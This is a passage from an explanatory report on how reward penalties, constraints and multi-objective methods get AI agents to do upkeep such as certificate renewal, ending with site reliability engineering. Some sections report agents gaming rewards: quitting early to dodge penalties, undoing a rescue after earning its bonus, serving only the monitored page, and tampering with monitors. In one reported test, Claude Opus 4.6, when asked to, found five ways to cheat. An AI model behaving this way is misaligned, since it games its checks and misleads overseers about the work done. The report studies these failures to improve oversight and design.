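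Upkeep bonuses have the same weakness, because no fixed bonus gives the right number of renewals. Suppose a certificate renewal takes the support agent as long as a ticket, and a ticket earns 1 point. With a bonus of 0.9 points per renewal, the agent never renews, and with 1.1 points it renews all day and closes no tickets. A penalty for each day without a valid certificate doesn't have this problem, since a second renewal on the same day avoids no further penalty. The designer can also give the bonus only when a renewal is due, provided the agent can't make renewals fall due sooner. A potential-based bonus is safe too, because no policy can raise its shaped return by looping (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But it wouldn't make a renewal worthwhile if it wasn't already.

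A penalty can lead an agent to end its run early. Suppose the support agent can end its run at any time for a reward of zero, and loses 30 points for each outage. Its best plan, with 3 units of upkeep, earns 5.5 points a day. But early in training it may not have tried upkeep, and without upkeep it loses 2 points a day on average. Quitting on the first morning scores higher than continuing without upkeep, and once the agent always quits, it never learns what upkeep would have earned. Any penalty above 25 points creates this problem, so a penalty between 20 and 25 would be safer here than one between 25 and 40, although the best plan is the same for both ranges.

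A fully trained agent can also stop early to avoid a penalty it expects. If it loses a point for each day without a valid certificate, it can end the run on day 47 and lose no points. The designer can prevent this by continuing to count failures after the agent stops, or by penalizing it for every duty still open when it stops.

An agent that can't quit may still respond to a penalty by doing less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. The researchers also tried automatic reports of the errors that earlier changes had caused, and their results suggest that these can help agents keep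 granting favours but in safer ways. This is a reason to tell an agent what its neglect of upkeep has broken, as well as deducting points for the neglect.

Finally, a penalty applies only to failures that somebody detects. If a monitor catches half of the support agent's outages at random, a penalty of 24 points has the same effect as one of 12, and the agent does 2 units of upkeep instead of 3. The owner can correct this by doubling the penalty. But if the monitor checks only the home page and the agent's policy can depend on which page is checked, the agent will maintain the home page and let the checkout fail. No penalty weight fixes this, because the agent is never penalized for a broken checkout. A heavier penalty may even draw effort away from duties that nobody measures, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of human workers.

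### Why side-effect penalties let a certificate expire

Since nobody can list every duty, a general penalty for side effects sounds appealing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - k \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state differs from it, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline in this literature is often what would have happened if the agent had taken no action.

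A penalty measured against that baseline doesn't encourage upkeep. If the agent does nothing, the certificate expires, just as it does in the baseline, so the difference is zero and the agent loses no points. If $d$ counts every difference, the agent actually loses points for renewing the certificate, because a valid certificate differs from the baseline.

The baseline determines which duties a penalty covers. The table applies when $d$ counts any difference and the penalty includes delayed effects.

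| What the penalty compares the world with | The certificate expires by itself | The agent leaves a temporary key behind |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Penalty | Penalty |
| The world if the agent had never acted | No penalty | Penalty |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | No penalty | Penalty only when it creates the key |

Under the third baseline, the key no longer counts against the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows this with a door that an agent has to open for its task. Leaving the door open causes damage later, but the agent has no incentive to close it, because once the door is open, it would also stay open if the agent did nothing. The paper recommends comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. That makes the agent clean up after itself, which covers an important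 group of upkeep duties, but not those that arise from something other than the agent's own actions.

Comparing the world with its starting state covers the certificate, but it also covers every other change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this comparison in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures of difference, the agent took the dish off the belt so the customer couldn't eat it. The equivalent in a web shop would be to stop customers from buying the stock.

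Adding a bonus for upkeep to a side-effect penalty can lead an agent to undo the upkeep after collecting the bonus. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty that used the no-action baseline, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An agent with a bonus for installing a patch could remove the patch afterwards. Comparing each action with skipping it kept the agent from putting the vase back in all their tests, as did some penalties that count only lost options. But neither makes the agent rescue the vase in the first place, so the reward for the rescue is still needed.

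Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a penalty measured against doing nothing can miss damage in systems that need constant attention. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so the driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The more a system depends on upkeep, the worse the outcome of doing nothing, and the more damage an agent can do without being penalized.

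### Several rewards for one language model

Developers who train language models often want to reward several things at once, such as working code, security and documentation. One way to do this is with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second model grades each attempt against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets. An owner can add "deletes temporary keys" to the list without writing a program to check it.

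A plain weighted sum lets an agent make up for one failure with success elsewhere. If a rubric has ten equal criteria and one concerns the key, an attempt that leaves the key exposed can still score 90%. If deleting the key made the agent miss two other criteria on average, the agent would score higher by leaving the key exposed. The designer can raise the duty's weight, or set the whole score to zero when an essential duty is undone, as CWE-bench does for patches that break a function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no method for specifying rewards suits every application. The difficulty of choosing weights for many duties at once is one reason designers turn to constraints.

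The grader also has to recognise missing work. The best existing model in Feng and colleagues' tests had a 93% detection rate and a 21% false-alarm rate. At those rates, deducting 10 points for every flagged log would take an average of 9.3 points from a careless agent and 2.1 from a careful one, so the effective penalty for carelessness would be 7.2 points. That model had to work out the obligations, so a grader given a rubric may do better.

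The size of a penalty can also change during training. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, deleting the key earns another 0.1, and one of eight attempts deletes the key.

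| Attempts that finish the task | Advantage of deleting the key, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| All eight | 3.0 |
| Four, including the one that deletes the key | 0.2 |

When all eight attempts finish the task, they differ only in the key, and the rescaling magnifies that difference. The advantage would be 3.0 even if the bonus were only 0.001. When half the attempts fail, the difference in the main result dominates. A small bonus for upkeep may therefore have little effect while the model is still learning the task and a large one later. A designer can keep the balance steadier by rescaling each reward separately before adding them.

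If none of the eight attempts deletes the key, they all lose the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the penalty. An agent that performs a duty in 1% of its attempts does so at least once in only 8% of groups of eight. In the other 92%, the agent would learn nothing about that duty from a penalty of any size. The designer first has to get the agent to perform the duty occasionally, for example by mentioning it in the instructions during training or by training on examples beforehand.

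Adding several scores together also hides what went wrong. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write a program to control ten agents in a version of Cleanup where agents lose a point for cleaning. The model revised the program three times, each time after a test. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise the average reward. In one it saw only that average, and in the other it also saw measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward and how late in the game they were still earning it.

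With the additional measures, the group's total reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 for programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.14 to 1.37 for programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gallego's explanation is that too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward but need opposite corrections. With too little, the apples run out early, and with too much, the cleaners get far less reward than the collectors. Models given the extra measures wrote programs that sent out more cleaners as pollution rose. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs per condition and Gemini's results overlapped. The models also revised code instead of learning from rewards. Still, the result supports reporting each duty separately, even to an agent whose reward is a single number.

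Adding measures doesn't help if the agent can alter them. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. Some changed the game itself, raising the reward by a factor of up to 59 and improving the other measures. Gallego found no such cheating in the main experiments, where nobody had asked for it.

An owner who can't retrain a model can state the penalty in its instructions, but models don't reliably act on the size of a penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined how models answer questions when wrong answers lose points. As the penalty rose, the models' decisions moved further from the best policy, and their scores became strongly negative. They could have avoided much of the loss by acting on the confidence they reported. Telling an agent that it will lose 24 points for an outage may therefore do less than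 telling it to check the disks every morning.

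## Can a constraint do it better?

A constraint lets the owner set how often the agent may fail, and training then adjusts the penalty to try to meet that limit. With a fixed penalty, the owner chooses how many points to deduct for each failure and finds out after training how often the agent fails.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The theory describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each duty, such as 1 on a day with an outage and 0 otherwise, and a limit on that cost. The problem is then

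$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every duty } k$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its average cost for duty $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost. A policy that exceeds a limit is not a solution, however much reward it earns.

The usual method combines the reward and the costs in one formula, the Lagrangian:

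$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training process itself adjusts. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy as if the designer had set a penalty of $\lambda_k$ points, then measures the failures and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big)$$

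The multiplier rises while the agent fails more often than the limit allows and falls while it fails less often. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier never changes, as *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for a reward that favours short reasoning.

Suppose the owner of the support agent from the worked example limits outages to 5% of days. Let $\eta$ be 12, and assume the agent finds its best plan in every round.

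| Round | Multiplier | Units on upkeep | Outage rate | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | +4.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0 | 40% | +4.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 1 | 20% | +1.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 2 | 10% | +0.6 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 2 | 10% | +0.6 |
| 21 | 20.4 | 3 | 5% | 0 |

Once the multiplier passes 20, a third unit of upkeep becomes worthwhile. That unit brings the outage rate to the limit, so the multiplier stops rising. The owner gets the same plan as with a 24-point penalty, without having to know which penalty to set.

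With unlimited data, this method is guaranteed to find the best policy that meets the limits, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). The guarantee requires, roughly, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) calls this condition "Slater-type regularity".

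The best policy may also have to be random. If the outage limit were 7%, two units of upkeep would be too few and three would be more than necessary. The agent would do best choosing two units on a random 40% of days and three on the rest. In training, the multiplier would hover around 20 while the agent's plan flipped between two and three units. Outages would average 7% over many rounds, but an owner who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a policy with 10% outages. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for language models, with updates designed to make the final policy converge, not just the average.

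### Game characters that have to recharge

In a project at the game company Ubisoft, Roy, Girgis and colleagues gave an early demonstration of using limits instead of hand-set penalties, described in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a character to reach a green tile in an arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The energy requirement is an upkeep duty because the character eventually runs out if it doesn't recharge, and recharging is a separate action from moving towards the tile.

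They began with fixed penalties. For each requirement, they tried seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on each combination.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Met the requirements and did well on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored the requirement when a penalty was too low and neglected the tile when it was too high. In theory, suitable weights should exist whenever the limits are achievable. But a grid of seven values can miss them, and training doesn't always find the best policy for a given set of weights.

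Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with limits and made three changes to the standard method. They used only costs that are 1 when the agent breaks a requirement and 0 otherwise, so each limit is the share of time the agent may break that requirement. A designer can set a limit of 1% without first running an agent to see what its costs tend to be, as some earlier researchers had to.

They also normalised the multipliers, so that these and the weight of the main reward always add up to 1:

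$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, and $a_0$ belongs to the main reward. In a test of normalisation, an agent was required for 7.5 million steps never to touch the ground, which is impossible, and was then given a feasible limit. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing until training broke down and the agent's performance collapsed.

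But if the weights add up to 1, demanding constraints can leave almost no weight for the main reward. An agent with five limits met all of them but neglected the main task, never learning to reach the tile. The third change therefore made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the tile in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short, the multiplier for success could also raise the weight of the main reward, so the agent earned more for each step toward the tile.

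With this addition, the agent reached the tile and met all five limits. An agent also met four limits and its success target in a much larger game world with buildings, mountains and tunnels, after up to 50 million steps of training. In that world, the character can't move while it recharges, so upkeep directly delays the main task.

The comparison with penalties isn't entirely fair. The agents in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five limits trained for 10 million, and a better search might have found penalties that work. Still, the designer of the constrained agent only had to choose limits, which have a plain meaning, whereas the penalty search took 343 training runs and found no good agent.

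### When tickets start paying double

A limit also keeps its effect when the other rewards change. Suppose the support agent's reward for each ticket rises from 1 point to 2. With a penalty of 24 points, the agent then does only 2 units of upkeep, as described earlier. Under the 5% limit, the multiplier rises to just over 40 and the agent still does 3 units.

The better result for the owner depends on why the ticket reward doubled. If the developer only changed its scale, tickets and outages matter to the owner as much as they did before. The best plan is still 3 units, so the limit gives the right amount of upkeep and the penalty gives too little.

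If each ticket really has become worth 2 points to the owner, and an outage still costs 24, the best plan changes:

| Units on upkeep | Value of tickets | Expected loss from outages | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.2 | 12.8 |

Now the penalty is right, and the owner loses 0.8 points a day because of the limit. The limit would also be wrong if outages did ten times as much damage, since the agent would still do 3 units when 6 would be best.

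A limit therefore suits an owner who knows what failure rate is acceptable, for example because a contract with customers specifies one. Other owners still have to compare tickets with outages, because a sensible limit depends on what each is worth. The final multiplier helps them check the limit they chose. If it settles above 40 points and the owner knows that an outage does 24 points of harm, the limit is too strict.

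Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that constraints take priority over everything else, so any policy that meets every limit ranks above any policy that breaks one. If the limit on outages is 5%, a plan with 5% outages and one ticket a day ranks above a plan with 5.1% outages and nine tickets. Few web shop owners would agree with that ranking, though they might accept it for a limit on the chance of losing all customer records.

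### Keeping the rewards separate

A penalty and a Lagrangian both combine several concerns into one number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a vector, or list, of rewards, with one entry for each objective. A policy's average results are then also a list, such as 7 tickets and 3 units of upkeep.

Two policies scored on several objectives can't always be ranked, because each may be better on a different objective. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires judging which objectives matter more.

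Roijers and colleagues give reasons to postpone that judgement. The right weights may be unknown during training, as when a transport system has to pay for pollution credits whose price changes daily. Or people may be unable to state the weights, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The owner of the support agent may not know how many tickets an outage is worth, but can look at the plans in the worked example and pick one. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produces such a set of options from a single model. After training it, the researchers set the multiplier by hand to a range of values and record the reward and the cost at each, without retraining.

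Some choices on the front are invisible to a weighted sum. Suppose an agent has three possible policies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on tickets and upkeep. The middle policy might score only 8 in total because switching between the two jobs wastes time. No policy dominates another, but the weighted totals are

| Weight on tickets | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
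| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

When the weights add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. So a designer could try every penalty weight and see only agents that neglect upkeep completely or do nothing but upkeep.

Other scoring methods do find the middle policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores each policy by its largest shortfall from the ideal on any objective. If the ideal is (10, 10), the middle policy's largest shortfall is 6 and the others' is 10, so the middle policy scores best.

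Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by importance and sets a sufficient level for each. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the capped value of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\hat{Q}_i(s, a) = \min\big(\tau_i,\; Q_i(s, a)\big)$$

where $Q_i$ is the total the agent can expect on objective $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the sufficient level. The agent compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. If upkeep comes first with a sufficient level of 3, the three policies score 0, 3 and 3 on it. The last two are tied, and the middle one wins on tickets. Without the cap, the agent would choose (0, 10) and close no tickets.

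This matches how many owners think about upkeep, but it is hard to train. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods had no guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply. Most reinforcement learning uses this equation to calculate a state's value from the states that follow it. Some agents trained with the earlier methods never reached their goal. Tercan and Prabhu offer fixes that help in many cases.

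### Total neglect in 70% of runs

The three-policy example changes if the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of each run. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of 5 tickets and 5 units of upkeep, which beats the middle policy on both. Because random mixing fills the gaps between policies, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats every point on the Pareto front as reachable with a weighted sum.

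But an agent can meet a limit on average upkeep while completely neglecting upkeep in most of its runs. Suppose the owner requires at least 3 units of upkeep on average. The agent's best response is to choose (10, 0) in 70% of runs and (0, 10) in the other 30%. That yields an average of 7 tickets and exactly 3 units of upkeep, which meets the limit and is better than the 4 tickets of the middle policy.

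*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains the difference with a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome and gains nothing from a good average. The same is true for an owner with a single server, though an owner with a thousand interchangeable servers might accept the average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, similarly warns that a safety limit on the average does not guarantee that any individual run will stay within it.

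The support agent has no reason to gamble like this, because its first units of upkeep do the most good and steady upkeep reaches 5% with the least effort. The danger arises when a small amount of upkeep does little good for the effort, for example when switching between jobs takes a lot of effort or a half-finished migration is useless.

The owner can avoid it by counting failed runs instead of averaging the amount of upkeep. The cost is 1 for any run with fewer than 3 units of upkeep and 0 otherwise. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the three policies then score $10 - \lambda$, 4 and 0, so the middle one wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 6. Even an ordinary penalty can now select this policy, which no weighted sum of tickets and upkeep could. If the owner allows 5% of runs to fail, the agent can neglect upkeep in at most 5% of runs.

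If no run may break the limit, something outside the policy has to enforce it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does this for mobile phone networks, where each base station has an energy budget and each user a limited number of handovers between stations. During training, multipliers push the agent to stay within these limits on average. In operation, a program blocks any action that would exceed what remains of the budget. The researchers turn the program off during training so that the agent can learn from its violations.

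Blocking actions works well for budgets and prohibitions. To enforce an upkeep duty, the program would have to block everything else until the agent had done it. For example, it could withhold new tickets from the support agent until the agent had renewed a certificate that was due, or prevent the agent from ending its run while a temporary key still existed.

### Limits out of reach and multipliers that overshoot

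An owner can easily set a limit that the agent can't meet. Even with all 10 units on upkeep, the support agent has outages on 0.04% of days. If the owner sets a limit of 0.01%, the multiplier rises forever. Once it passes 2,560, the agent closes no tickets and still breaks the limit. Normalised multipliers keep training stable in such a case, but they can't make the limit achievable. A multiplier that never stops rising is a useful warning that the limit is too strict, the agent can't do the work or the measurement is wrong.

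It can also mean that training has been too short. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained simulated robots to run within a speed limit. After a million interactions, its own method still broke the limit on both tasks with a four-legged robot. Two standard methods met it, but only because their robots had barely learned to move. With ten times as many interactions, one of them met the limit while running well. A speed limit is a prohibition, so robots can meet it by hardly moving, but an agent that did nothing would break an upkeep limit from the start.

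Rare failures make the multiplier erratic. An agent exactly at the 5% limit has no outages in 36% of 20-day periods and at least two in 26%. If training updates the multiplier every 20 days, it will often lower the penalty for an agent that was just lucky. Longer periods reduce this noise, but the agent may have changed its behaviour by the time the multiplier changes. Roy and colleagues found that very frequent updates based on old data made their multipliers overshoot. They settled on updating the agent every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest data.

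### Doing no more than the limit requires

An agent gains nothing from doing better than its limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery above 10% by stopping to recharge. Its battery may be low in at most 1% of cases. As training went on, the multipliers fell and the failure rates rose towards the limit. The researchers regard this as a success, because the agent used the freedom it had to reach its goal.

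An owner may welcome this less. If the limit on outages is 10%, the support agent does 2 units of upkeep and stops, although a third would save the owner 1.2 points and mean only one fewer ticket handled. A penalty of 24 points would get it to do the third unit. The owner can use both, so that the penalty gives the agent a reason to make every worthwhile improvement and the limit still applies if the penalty is too low. Reliability engineers deliberately use the failures a target still allows, which they call an error budget.

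### When the monitor miscounts

Lagrangian training compares a measured failure rate with the limit, so it can be no more accurate than the measurement. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that if the measured rate exceeds the true rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles at a positive value below its maximum, the true failure rate is the limit minus $b$. If the error is too large, the multiplier instead stays at zero or climbs to the maximum the designer has set.

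All of these outcomes can occur with the support agent and its 5% limit:

| Monitor | Multiplier | Units on upkeep | True outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Settles | 3 | 5% |
| Catches half of all outages | Settles | 2 | 10% |
| Catches one outage in ten | Stays at zero | 0 | 40% |
| Also raises a false alarm on 6% of quiet days | Rises to its maximum | Up to 10 | Down to 0.04% |

The monitor that catches one outage in ten reports a rate of 4% when the agent does no upkeep, so the limit never takes effect. With the false alarms, the reported rate never falls below 5% however much upkeep the agent does, and the agent may stop closing tickets altogether. Accurate ranking doesn't help, because a monitor can rank every bad day above every good one and still report the wrong overall rate.

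The agent may also exploit the measurement, as it can with any reward. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that agents can game badly specified constraints. A multiplier may make this more likely than a fixed penalty would, because it keeps rising until the measured rate falls. If real upkeep can't lower that rate but tampering with the monitor can, training will eventually make tampering worthwhile.

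### Limits for language models

Constraints are harder to enforce in language models because group relative policy optimisation, the common method described earlier, divides the differences in reward between attempts by the spread of those rewards. When the attempts differ only in whether they perform one duty, this division cancels the multiplier, so the multiplier can climb from 0.1 to 10 without affecting the model.

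Han observed this in a model that answers questions about images. The aim was to limit harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests to 10% each. With ordinary rescaling, the multiplier for harmful answers rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of adversarial test requests, more than the 8.9% for a model trained without limits. The solution is either not to divide by the spread or, as Girgis and colleagues propose, to rescale the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

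The scorer was a second problem. It reported an average refusal rate of 18% on harmless requests when the true rate was 2%, so training kept pushing the model to refuse less. Han corrected the scorer using a few hundred labelled answers. These are averages over three training runs, all with separate rescaling in the versions with limits:

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
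|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction accounts for most of the benefit. Tighter limits also reduced harm, but the rate of harmful answers didn't match the limit exactly. In one set of runs, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% harmful answers. The limit applies to the scorer's output on the training requests, and the test requests were different.

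Girgis and colleagues applied their version to a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a car. They wanted it to meet each of three requirements in 99% of scenes: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. A scene's overall benchmark score drops to zero if the car fails any of these.

| Training | Overall score | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress along the route |
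|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Weighted sum with hand-tuned weights | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Limits | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Limits gave the best result here, but progress was slower. On a harder set of artificial scenes, an older Lagrangian method did slightly better. Neither the 99% target for the drivable area nor the target for collisions was met in testing, so setting a limit in training does not guarantee that it will hold in new situations.

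The poor result for the benchmark score matters for upkeep because that score multiplies its essential parts, as the Cyber Grand Challenge's did. If a multiplied score is used as a training reward, failing at one duty makes the whole reward zero, so the reward doesn't rise when the agent improves at another. A designer may do better to train with separate limits and keep the multiplied score for the final evaluation.

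In a test on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and correctness a constraint. This resembles an upkeep problem because short answers are easy to produce if they don't have to be correct. With a 7-billion-parameter model, an existing method, which rescales each reward separately and then adds them up, produced answers that averaged 127 tokens and were correct 76.8% of the time. The constrained method's answers were twice as long and were correct 88.7% of the time.

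None of these experiments gave an agent a duty such as installing patches or renewing certificates. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that most multi-objective work on language models concerns broad qualities such as helpfulness and rarely addresses agents' individual actions. Its own method trains agents to solve problems correctly and use tools efficiently. That could work against upkeep, because a goal of using few tools would make a check for backups wasteful unless correctness depended on it. For robots, *Physical AI* reports that a constrained method called SafeVLA reduced safety costs while maintaining success at the main task, but only for the hazards the researchers tested.

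### Two levels to keep in range

Many owners will state a limit in the agent's instructions instead of training on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep quantities in range when a prompt asks them to. In one task, the model had to hold two independent levels near 100 for 100 steps. Random changes pushed the levels up or down, and at each step the model chose how much to add to each. If a level was too high, the model only had to wait.

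Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded when they had one level to maintain. With two, they often began well but later raised one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 100, that level was 10,978 above its target, although the model received the figure at every step. In other runs, a model let one level drift.

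Another task asked the models to balance two quantities with diminishing returns, so adding to the neglected one was always worth more than adding to the other. Both models tended to pursue one quantity and neglect the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly for the first few steps, then shifted towards the first quantity and put everything into it from step 11 on. An explicit hint to balance the two helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

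Both models are old, so newer ones may do much better, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures but no failure rates. The pattern still matters for long-running agents, because a short test would have ended before many of the failures began. The researchers suggest several possible causes. A model may imitate its own recent actions, or training on weighted sums of rewards may have taught it to favour extremes, as in the three-policy example. They propose training with rewards that level off as a quantity grows, which would make balance the best strategy.

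*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a task closer to real upkeep. Five language models each control a heater and a fan to follow a changing target temperature, making a decision every minute for about six hours. In some versions, the prompt also asks the model to use one of the two devices as little as possible. In another version, the two best models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, could test their next ten minutes of actions in a simulator before choosing an action. A support agent could likewise use a simulator to check whether its plan for the day would leave a disk full by evening.

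## How do reliability engineers protect upkeep, and does it carry over to agents?

Human teams also neglect upkeep when they get credit only for other work. Site reliability engineering, which Google has developed since 2003 to run its online services, is its method of preventing this. The method resembles constrained training because engineers set a limit on failures and change their priorities when a service exceeds it.

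### Two teams with opposite goals

Companies used to hire system administrators to run software that a separate team had written. According to Google's *Introduction*, this set the two teams against each other, because developers wanted to release features quickly and administrators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. At Google, roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Administrators therefore added reviews before each launch, sometimes with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by presenting their launches as smaller updates that needed less review.

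Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends separating jobs like this, so that somebody is responsible for the work that is hard to measure. But the separation creates conflicting incentives. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that companies evaluate developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on reliability. A team judged only on outages would do best if nobody ever released anything.

### 43 minutes a month

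Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines three terms. A service level indicator measures how well a service works, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is a target for that measurement. A service level agreement is a contract with users that sets consequences, such as refunds, for missing the target.

The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective still allows. With an objective of 99.9% availability over 30 days, the full budget is

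$$(1 - 0.999) \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

The limit in the worked example, outages on at most 5% of days, allows 1.5 outage days in the same period. That sounds far more generous, but minutes and outage days measure different things:

| Outages in 30 days | Total downtime | 99.9% availability | Outages on at most 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on each of 20 days | 40 minutes | Met | Missed (67% of days) |
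| One whole day | 1,440 minutes | Missed | Met (3.3% of days) |

An owner whose customers can reload the page would probably choose the first measure. The second makes more sense if any interruption ruins a day's work, for example by stopping a long calculation.

Google advises against aiming for 100% availability. Users can't tell 99.999% from 100%, because their own devices and internet connections fail more often than a 99.999% available service does. In one of Google's examples, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring a service that earns $1 million another $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. For the same reason, a fourth unit of upkeep wasn't worth doing in the worked example.

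### What happens when the budget runs out

Developers may release new features while some of the error budget remains. Once it is gone, releases stop and engineers work on reliability. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for a game service. If the service exceeds its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete outage with a 99.9% availability target, the team must investigate it and commit to at least one top-priority fix.

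The error budget gives each team a reason to care about the other's goal. An outage threatens the developers' own launches, and Google reports that developers push for more testing when the budget is nearly used up. Reliability engineers no longer aim for zero outages, so they have less reason to resist a release while there is budget left. But the rule works only if somebody can enforce it. Google concedes that developers may not accept a halt to releases for the rest of a quarter unless their managers insist on it.

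### A cap on routine work

Google also limits upkeep by letting its reliability engineers spend at most half their time on operational work, which includes answering alerts, handling tickets and "toil", Google's word for manual, repetitive tasks. They are supposed to spend the other half writing software that makes such work unnecessary. Google's *Eliminating Toil* explains that upgrades, restarts and alerts can quickly take over a team's time if nobody keeps track of them.

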